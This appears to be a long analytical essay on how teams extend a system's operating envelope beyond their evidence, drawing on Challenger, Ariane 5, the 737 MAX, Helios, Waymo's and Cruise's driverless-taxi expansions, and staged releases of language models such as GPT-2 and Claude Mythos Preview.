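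The chart left out every flight without damage, because its makers thought those flights told them nothing about temperature. The Rogers Commission put them back. Of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, 3 had damage. Of the 4 flights at 63°F or below, all 4 did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

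or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because it groups the four coldest flights after seeing the results, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley went further and estimated the risk at 31°F. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT))

where p is the probability of damage, T is the temperature, and the data determine a and b. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the estimate to about 2 per cent.

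Those figures are much less certain than they look. The flight data cover only 53°F and above, so the curve's shape at 31°F comes largely from the formula. In a student reanalysis, Jackson predicted that about four of the six primary O-rings would be damaged at 36°F, but the 95 per cent intervals ran from one to all six. Predicting an accident from O-ring damage adds further uncertainty, since seven flights had damaged O-rings without an accident. NASA could not have predicted the loss of Challenger from these statistics, but it could have learned from them that the flight record gave no support for launching.

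Thiokol's engineers already suspected as much. One of them, Robert Ebeling, later told the Rogers Commission that the forecast was "way below our data base" and below the temperatures for which they had qualified the booster. The company advised against launching below 53°F. Its managers then reversed that advice, despite the engineers' continued opposition, and told NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive". The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the original recommendation. Inconclusive data about an untried temperature should have been a reason to wait for warmer weather, but they were used to justify launching.

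A fairly simple test would have revealed the problem. After the accident, engineers built a small rig that reproduced the widening gap. When they squeezed the O-ring as tightly as in the failed joint, it did not seal at 25°F, was marginal at 40 and 50°F, and sealed consistently only at 55°F and above. In a looser joint it usually sealed even at 25°F, so a team that tested only loose joints might have been falsely reassured.

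NASA had also been loosening its limits for years. The original design allowed no O-ring erosion. When erosion appeared, managers accepted up to 0.090 inches of it, because an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory. In April 1985 an O-ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, when the predicted maximum was 0.070. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. Its reviews concentrated on problems outside previous experience, so reviewers stopped treating damage as a problem once it had happened often enough. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". Gulfstream made a similar mistake when it kept testing the G650 after two unexplained rolls.

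### Ariane 5: old software on a new rocket

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up after about 40 seconds. Its guidance units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, were almost identical to those on the successful Ariane 4 and ran practically the same software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the failed conversion of a single number.

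The software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If such a value peaked at 10,000 on one rocket and 50,000 on another, the conversion would always work on the first and always fail on the second. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and its horizontal bias exceeded the 16-bit limit within 37 seconds of the start of ignition.

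The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart. A backup unit protects well against random hardware faults, but not against a design error that both units share.

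The failed calculation aligned the guidance unit before launch and had no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that they could quickly restart a countdown that was interrupted late, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature. The Board presumed that the team kept it because changing software that worked well seemed unwise. That is usually sensible, but here the unchanged software was running on a different rocket.

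Ariane 4's flight record gave no evidence that the software could handle higher horizontal velocities. Ariane 4 could not get near the software's limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, so even a thousand more successful flights would not have revealed the fault. Any statistical argument for applying that record to Ariane 5 would have needed separate evidence that the new rocket's trajectory demanded no more of the software.

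The engineers came close to finding the fault when they identified seven variables whose conversion could cause an error, but they protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and believed that those variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

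Engineers could have tested the unit on the ground by putting it on a turntable and feeding it simulated signals for the accelerations they expected in flight. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but dropped this in 1992, partly because the test signals would not have been precise enough. The Board accepted that the reasons were technically valid, but thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better than leaving the units out.

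The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its limits. If the guidance unit's statement had included a maximum horizontal velocity, an engineer could have compared it with the planned trajectory without having to find the faulty line of code.

### Boeing 737 MAX: more authority at lower speeds

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected how it handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane handle like the earlier models. When the nose rose too far in manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

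Boeing originally let MCAS move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, according to the Indonesian accident report quoted by AirInsight. Lower speeds call for larger tail movements because the force on a tail falls with the square of speed. At half the speed, the tail has to move about four times as far to have the same effect.

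MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019. ThePrint reports that the two accidents killed 346 people.

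After the change in authority, Boeing needed to reassess what an MCAS malfunction could do. It had classed such a malfunction as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that, because of this lower rating, Boeing did not use a flight simulator to test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated wrong activation of MCAS.

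The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, and MCAS could reset and activate again. Two activations that the pilots did not counteract could therefore move the tail by 5 degrees. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that repeated activations in effect gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of tail movement as three separate safety issues. Because refunds can also be repeated, the airline's agent needs a cap on their total as well as the $200 limit on each.

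Boeing's safety case also relied on pilots responding to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, an assumption that followed FAA guidance. The Lion Air crew took longer, and AirInsight notes that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS in their manuals. The crew was thus the fallback for a system it did not know existed. Besides MCAS, the Indonesian investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, the pilots and a component supplier.

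Boeing was in the best position to know, since it had made the change and chosen the hazard rating. The House Transportation Committee's final report refers to a 10-second "catastrophic" MCAS test scenario involving a Boeing test pilot. The most useful check would have been to put ordinary crews in a simulator at low speed, give MCAS a false sensor reading, and let it keep activating. Comparing two sensors would have addressed a different part of the problem by letting MCAS detect when one was wrong.

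### Helios: a changed aircraft in smooth air

NASA and AeroVironment developed Helios, a remotely piloted, solar-powered flying wing with a span of 247 feet. In August 2001 it climbed to 96,863 feet, a record for sustained horizontal flight by a winged aircraft. The team then rebuilt it to fly through the night on a hydrogen fuel cell. The new version broke up on its second flight, on 26 June 2003, and fell into the Pacific off Hawaii without injuring anyone.

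*Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap* (Noll, Brown and colleagues, 2004) explains that the changes were large. The weight rose 46 per cent, from 1,585 to 2,320 pounds. The earlier version had spread its weight along the wing, whereas the new one carried a 520-pound fuel cell at the centre and a 165-pound hydrogen tank towards each tip, on much the same structure. Earlier flights were therefore poor evidence of how the new wing would bend.

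The team knew that the aircraft would become unstable if its wing bent upwards by more than about 30 feet. It did not expect this, because its analysis failed to predict how strongly the new wing would react to turbulence. The first long flight, on 7 June, seemed to support the analysis. The wing bent as predicted and the aircraft handled well for about 15 hours, but the air was unusually smooth. Noll and colleagues suggest that this flight may have created "false confidence".

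The team noticed that the weather on the first flight had been unrepresentative. Before the second flight, they altered the propellers, wingtips and automatic controls so that the aircraft would handle normal conditions better. The air was also rougher on the second flight, so both the system and the conditions had changed.

Before takeoff, readings of small vertical air movements, a sign of turbulence, rose from 0.4 to as much as 0.8 metres per second. The team's limit was 1.0, so the flight could go ahead, but the meteorologist warned that these were the highest readings he had seen for a takeoff. The weather was inside the operating envelope but outside the verified region, because the new aircraft had never flown in air that rough.

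About 15 minutes after takeoff, the wing twice bent upwards by about 30 feet. Each time, the aircraft began to pitch up and down, then recovered by itself. Two ground crews were handing over control at the time, and neither noticed. Strain on the wing reached the highest level the team had measured. About ten minutes later, the pilot said the strains had been negligible, and an engineer corrected him. Soon after, the wing bent by about 40 feet. The swings in airspeed roughly doubled with each cycle until the aircraft dived at about two and a half times its maximum design speed and broke up.

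A live display of the wing's bend, with an abort threshold well below 30 feet, might have given the crew more warning, though they would also have needed a reliable way to flatten the wing. Low-altitude flights in gradually rougher air would have been a better check. The team had made six low-altitude flights in 1999, after an earlier enlargement of the aircraft. In 2003 the programme was in its final year and could not extend its schedule or budget, so another low-altitude test was harder to consider. Noll and colleagues recommended more incremental flight testing after large changes.

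### Four ways to outrun the evidence

| How the team left the verified region | Accident | What changed | A check that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went past the data on a known variable | Challenger | Joint temperature of about 28°F, against a previous low of 53°F | Test the seal at the forecast temperature |
| Reused a component in a new envelope | Ariane 5 | Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast | Run the component on the new trajectory |
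| Enlarged a function's authority | 737 MAX | Tail movement raised from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and extended to low speed | Simulate the worst malfunction, including repeats |
| Changed the system | Helios | 46 per cent more weight, concentrated in three places | Repeat the early flights, then add turbulence gradually |

A monitor that compares current conditions with a written list would catch only some of these failures. It could have stopped Challenger's launch if the list had included joint temperature. It could have flagged Ariane 5's velocity only if somebody had written down the guidance software's limit. It would probably have missed the danger on Lion Air flight 610, because the flight-control software's greater authority was part of the aircraft and not a condition of the flight. Helios did pass such a check, because its turbulence readings were within the limit.

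A team should therefore record the range for each condition, along with which version of the system produced the evidence, what that version was allowed to do, and what it was connected to. For the airline's agent, raising the refund limit resembles the MCAS change, and retraining resembles the rebuilding of Helios. Moving a fraud detector from short chats to long email threads resembles the reuse of Ariane 4's software.

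The categories can overlap. Boeing extended MCAS to new speeds and gave it more authority, while Helios carried more weight and flew in rougher air. When several things change together, testing each one separately can miss how they interact.

### The extrapolations that worked

These four cases are a biased sample, because many teams go beyond their evidence and nothing bad happens, so nobody holds an inquiry. The January 1985 shuttle flight was colder than any before it and came back safely. The predecessors of the rebuilt Helios set altitude records of 50,500, 70,500, 80,200 and 96,863 feet while the wing grew from about 100 to 247 feet. A rule against exceeding past experience would have prevented those flights too.

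Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, says the Rogers Commission found that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". Before Challenger's launch, though, temperature was one of several suspected causes of joint damage. NASA had raised the pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which seemed to make holes in the protective putty. The share of flights with damage to the nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent at the lowest pressure to 88 per cent at the highest, so an engineer in 1985 had good reason to worry about leak checks as well as cold weather.

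To see how this bias can mislead, suppose teams go beyond their data 1,000 times and 10 of those steps end in accidents. Engineers object to 300 of the steps, including 9 of the 10 that go wrong. An investigator who studies only the accidents will find an ignored warning in 90 per cent of them and may conclude that the warnings were obviously right. Yet only 9 of the 300 objections, or 3 per cent, were to steps that ended in accidents. The objections were still worth heeding, because steps that drew one were about 20 times as likely to end in an accident as the other 700, of which only 1 did.

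We can judge a decision most fairly by asking what the team could have checked beforehand, and how much time and money the check would have taken. By that standard, it is a weak defence of the Challenger launch to say that the danger was clear only in hindsight. Engineers warned about the cold the night before, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day. The Ariane 5 team had singled out the variable that failed, and could feasibly have tested it on the ground. Boeing knew it had increased MCAS's authority and could have tested the larger movement in a simulator.

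Even without foreseeing the exact failure, the Helios team could have seen that it had little evidence for flying in rougher air. It had changed the aircraft a great deal and knew that its one long flight had been in unusually calm air. In the team's defence, the failure is easier to see in hindsight. The available analysis methods could not predict how the new wing would behave in turbulence, and Noll and colleagues credit the team with creating most of the world's knowledge of this kind of aircraft.

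Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, offer a way to include this kind of doubt in a risk estimate before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a team claims that the chance of an accident per flight is at most q_L, and has confidence p_L that the claim is right. If the claim is wrong, the chance could be as high as q_H. The overall chance of an accident on the next flight is then at most

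p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

In one example, a team claims a risk of one in a billion and is 99 per cent sure the claim is right, but the risk would be one in a thousand if it were wrong. The bound on the overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt, so lowering the claimed risk to one in a trillion would barely reduce the bound.

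The same calculation applies to a component that will certainly fail if an assumption is false, as on Ariane 5. If engineers are 99 per cent sure of the assumption, they are accepting up to a 1 per cent chance of losing the rocket. That risk would easily justify a ground test, even though the test would probably find nothing.

The hard part is choosing p_L and q_H. Bishop and colleagues think that carefully prepared safety claims are usually not wrong in very dangerous ways, but they call for data on how often such claims fail and how badly. Accident reports can't provide the failure rate because they leave out the successes. To measure it, developers would have to log each step beyond their evidence when they take it, include a prediction of what will happen, and keep the record whether or not anything goes wrong.

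## Extending the area and conditions of a driverless taxi service

Waymo has been expanding the operating envelope of its driverless taxis in public for long enough that outsiders can examine the steps. It began testing in 2009. By 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles, mostly with a trained driver ready to take over, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

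### From test drivers to paying passengers

Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015. It gave rides to a selected group of Phoenix residents from 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Waymo supported an early application to run driverless cars in California with 5 million miles of driving on public roads, more than a billion simulated miles a year and thousands of tests. A driver had supervised most of the road miles, and 5 million miles is enough to learn a good deal about minor crashes but very little about deaths.

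California divides the process into smaller steps by requiring separate permits to carry passengers with a safety driver, to carry them without one, and to charge for either kind of ride. Waymo got its first passenger permit in July 2019, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). It began charging for rides with a safety driver in March 2022 and received permission for free driverless rides that November, as TechYes' *Waymo provide fully driverless rides san francisco california* (2022) reports. It could charge for driverless rides from August 2023.

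Waymo (2023) reported that its cars had been in two collisions serious enough to report to the police during their first million driverless miles. The average American vehicle is in about 3.3 such crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about a 36 per cent chance of having two or fewer over the same distance. The result was encouraging, but a million miles was too few to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

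Waymo then expanded its California service area three times. The dates come mainly from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) letter approving the latest expansion.

| Area or vehicle added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | November 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
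| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| San Diego, Sacramento and other areas; the Ojai vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

Outside California, Waymo opened to the public in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June. In July 2026 it said it would soon test rides without a safety driver in cities including Denver, Tampa and Las Vegas, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*. After the August 2026 approval in California, the company said it would expand there gradually, so passengers may not yet be able to get a ride in a newly approved area.

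### Who approves an expansion

An expansion in California needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles, then from the staff of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Cities can object but have no veto. CPUC (2024) lists protests against the Los Angeles expansion from the city's transport department and four other bodies. Staff approved the expansion anyway, and the full Commission upheld their decision that June.

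San Diego's transit agency objected to the latest expansion on safety grounds. It feared stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. CPUC staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. But the DMV had approved the expansion in November, before the outage and before Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooding and freeway construction zones.

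The CPUC's staff asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions. The DMV can also restrict a permit later, as it did for freeways in November 2026. But the procedure the CPUC describes did not require the DMV to reconsider the San Diego expansion after nine months of new evidence. A regulator could fix this by giving each approval an expiry date or requiring the company to update its evidence just before it starts carrying passengers.

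These steps do not require federal approval. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls, but does not approve each new city or software release.

### Opening the freeways

In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway trips to some members of the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* cites as evidence "millions of miles" of freeway driving with employees and guests, along with testing and preparation with safety officials. Waymo published no freeway crash rate or comparison with human drivers.

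By March 2025, the DMV had approved a domain that included freeways and all speed limits, so the November step seems to have needed no new permission. Waymo was extending its own working limits within a much larger certified envelope, and it decided for itself when the freeway evidence was good enough.

Freeways are easier in some ways, since they have few pedestrians and little cross traffic, but mistakes there can do more damage. A car has about 3.4 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 35 mph. Stopping in the lane is often a reasonable fallback on a city street, but it can cause a crash on a freeway.

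### Waymo's acceptance criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. A release here means a particular combination of software, hardware, vehicle and use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies the same review to new areas, new vehicles and safety-relevant software updates.

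| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
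| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human rates |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop, slow down or get stranded when they should not |
| Rules of the road | How well the cars obey traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Behaviour in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
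| Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm that each software bug could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Progress in resolving known risks rated above "very low" |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the option of suspending service |

Each method has an owner, who reports the results to a steering committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

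The board can approve a release with limits. It can leave out a condition such as denser fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total miles, or allow more of those miles in some cities than others. The cap works much like a confidence horizon, because expected harm is the rate of harm multiplied by the miles driven. If the board is confident only that serious crashes happen less than once every 5 million miles, a cap of 1 million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes below 0.2.

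The paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider cannot use it to check whether a release passed. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study covering several companies, finds that releases depend on a mix of test results, requirements and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold.

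Waymo also combines the twelve results by judgement, with no formal ranking among them. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened. But outsiders can't tell how much a strong result on crashes could make up for a weak one on traffic law.

### The safety results to June 2026

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human crash rates as exact.

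| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The human rates come from police reports in the same counties, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo counts all of its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

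Those intervals do not account for every source of uncertainty. Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police. Waymo adjusts for this when it counts all injuries but not when it counts serious ones, so the serious-injury comparison probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are. The comparison does not adjust for time of day. It also combines data from several years of software versions, so an older version's good record can hide a problem in the newest one.

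An independent estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found fewer crashes, with a reduction of 68 per cent over about 50 million driverless miles. It counted crashes that a driver would probably have reported to the police, including many without injuries, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's.

Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Atlanta had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which Waymo reports as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and cars no safer than human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.35 crashes per million miles (the zero-failure bound), which is above the human rate of 0.22. Until the cars have driven more miles in Atlanta, the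 case for operating there depends on assuming that they do about as well there as elsewhere.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference, which is consistent with RAND's minimum of 275 million miles without a death. The five cities also get very little snow, so the results provide no evidence about winter driving in Denver.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. The city results are a poor substitute for freeway data. About 63 per cent of the reduction in injury crashes came from fewer crashes at intersections and fewer crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, all of which are much rarer on freeways. Rear-end injury crashes, which also happen on freeways, fell by only 48 per cent. City driving is reasonable evidence that the cars' sensors and basic collision avoidance work, but it can't establish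 how often the cars crash at freeway speeds or whether they recognise a closed lane.

Crash rates also miss violations that do not hurt anyone. In the incidents behind the school-bus and freeway recalls, the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, so the table does not include those failures.

### Recalls and investigations

The table compares the main problems to the conditions in Waymo's California statement. Some incidents happened in other states, where different documents may apply, but the statement is a useful guide to what Waymo says its system can handle.

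| Problem | Inside the declared domain? | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, from September 2025 | Yes: city streets in ordinary weather | Changed the software and kept the full service |
| Driving into flooded lanes, April 2026 | Yes: all rain and all speed limits | Added weather limits and changed its maps |
| Entering freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Yes: freeways, with no exclusion for construction | Left Phoenix freeways, then all freeways, and changed the software |
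| Entering closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Yes, for the same reason | Left all freeways after California's ban |
| Moving off despite police hand signals, recalled November 2026 | Yes: ordinary traffic control | Changed the software |

A monitor that checked only whether the car was inside its declared domain would have raised no alarm in any of these cases. (A closed lane is somewhere no ordinary car should be, but the road leading to it was permitted.)

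#### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars drove past such buses because of software that the company released on 20 August 2025 and deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses. The new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus moved on because the software classified them as blocking it.

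Waymo's criteria that a car should avoid impeding traffic and obey the law conflict here. The failure also shows why a mileage record should state which software version it covers. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA (2025), but none of those miles were driven on the August release. At about 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven roughly 18 million miles between the wide deployment and the end of the repair.

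Waymo's monitoring found the first known incident on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such incidents identified the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation the same month, after a car in Atlanta drove around a bus near children getting off. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would do so and noted that the district had documented 19 incidents. Waymo believed its software changes were enough and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

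By late January, the Austin district had counted 23 violations, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). One of the later violations, on 12 January, had a different cause. The car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The earlier fix could not have prevented this, because the car was acting on its human fallback's answer.

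Keeping cars off the relevant roads at school times would have covered unknown causes as well as the ones that engineers had found and could fix in software. Waymo could reasonably object that human drivers also pass school buses, as five other vehicles did on 12 January, and that some riders would have switched to human drivers. But because children were at risk, the case for pausing service while Waymo checked its repair was strong, and a pause of a few hours each school day would have disrupted the service little.

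In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the repair, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. That count would include the remote worker's mistake, so it does not prove that the original fault survived. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

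NHTSA is also investigating a collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school at drop-off time and suffered minor injuries. How fast a careful driver would have passed the school matters as much as how quickly the car braked. The investigation is still open and does not establish that the system was defective.

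#### Freeway closures

Waymo narrowed its service more readily on freeways, but not enough at first. After the construction-zone incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, it restricted freeway driving only in that city, according to EVwire. That limit made sense only if the problem was local. Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incidents.

Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the Phoenix cars missed the ramp signs, whereas the Bay Area cars drove between the cones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Fixing only the recognition of ramp signs would have left the Bay Area fault in place.

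The 13 incidents happened on three days, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fleet can go for weeks without an incident and then have several in one day. Those weeks are weaker evidence of safety than one would expect from the number of cars and miles. A better measure would be how many different closures the cars had handled correctly.

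Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Since its driverless cars had been off the freeways, the evidence for returning must have come mainly from simulation, closed courses or supervised driving. That evidence proved insufficient. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

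California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. Its recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways. Waymo should return in stages, perhaps starting on a few freeways where it gets reliable notice of every closure, and with a person supervising the driving until the cars have handled many different closures.

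### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, received permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco on 10 August 2023, the same day as Waymo. Less than a month later, it halved its fleet in the city after a series of incidents, according to California Globe (2024).

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

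Another driver was partly responsible for the first impact, but the dragging was a technical failure of the Cruise car. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was underneath. The car then pulled over, which is a sensible fallback after a minor bump but here caused further injury. The crash happened on a city street inside Cruise's approved area.

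Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that the old software would have caused a similarly dangerous event once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so the chance that it had already seen such an event was between 5 and 39 per cent. Even an honest and careful developer could therefore have missed this fault before expanding.

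The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and showed, or tried to show, a video of the crash, but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that poor internet connections had interrupted some of the showings. The firm did not establish that staff had intended to deceive anyone, but it blamed the reporting failure on poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

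On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the safety risk and the misrepresentation. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports, and separately admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only reason the service ended.

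Engineers could correct the car's response to a collision with a software update, but that would not restore the DMV's confidence, because the DMV depends on a company's own data to judge whether an envelope is safe. If a company leaves out the worst part of one crash, its regulator has reason to doubt its other reports of minor crashes and uneventful miles. This weakens the evidence for the whole envelope, including the parts where the car drives well.

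When Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026, it did not publicly disclose the details of the construction-zone incidents, although it says it notified state and federal regulators. But in November the DMV could tell which part of Waymo's service was failing, and it barred Waymo from freeways while still allowing it on city streets. With Cruise, the DMV suspended all driverless operation.

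## Releasing a language model to more people in stages

A developer can expand a language model's operating envelope without changing the model, by admitting more users, admitting users it knows less about, or permitting uses it had blocked. Doubling the number of security engineers with access mostly produces more of the same requests, so the added risk comes from rare failures. Opening the model to anyone with an email address also lets in people who want to misuse it. Letting the engineers write attack programs as well as look for flaws expands the envelope without adding any users.

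### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model.

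OpenAI said it had learned that people found the text convincing, though the full model scored only slightly higher for credibility than the August version (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). Extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought this was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

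That last finding was weaker than it sounds, because the people most likely to misuse GPT-2 had less reason to use the smaller versions. OpenAI had promised to revisit its strategy after six months, but did not say what level of misuse would end the releases. It also did not fully control the schedule, since two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own replica of the full model in August.

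### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could be used for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them, with little human help. In an outside test, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert an estimated ten hours or more. Defenders could use the same skills to find and repair flaws, so Anthropic decided to give them access first.

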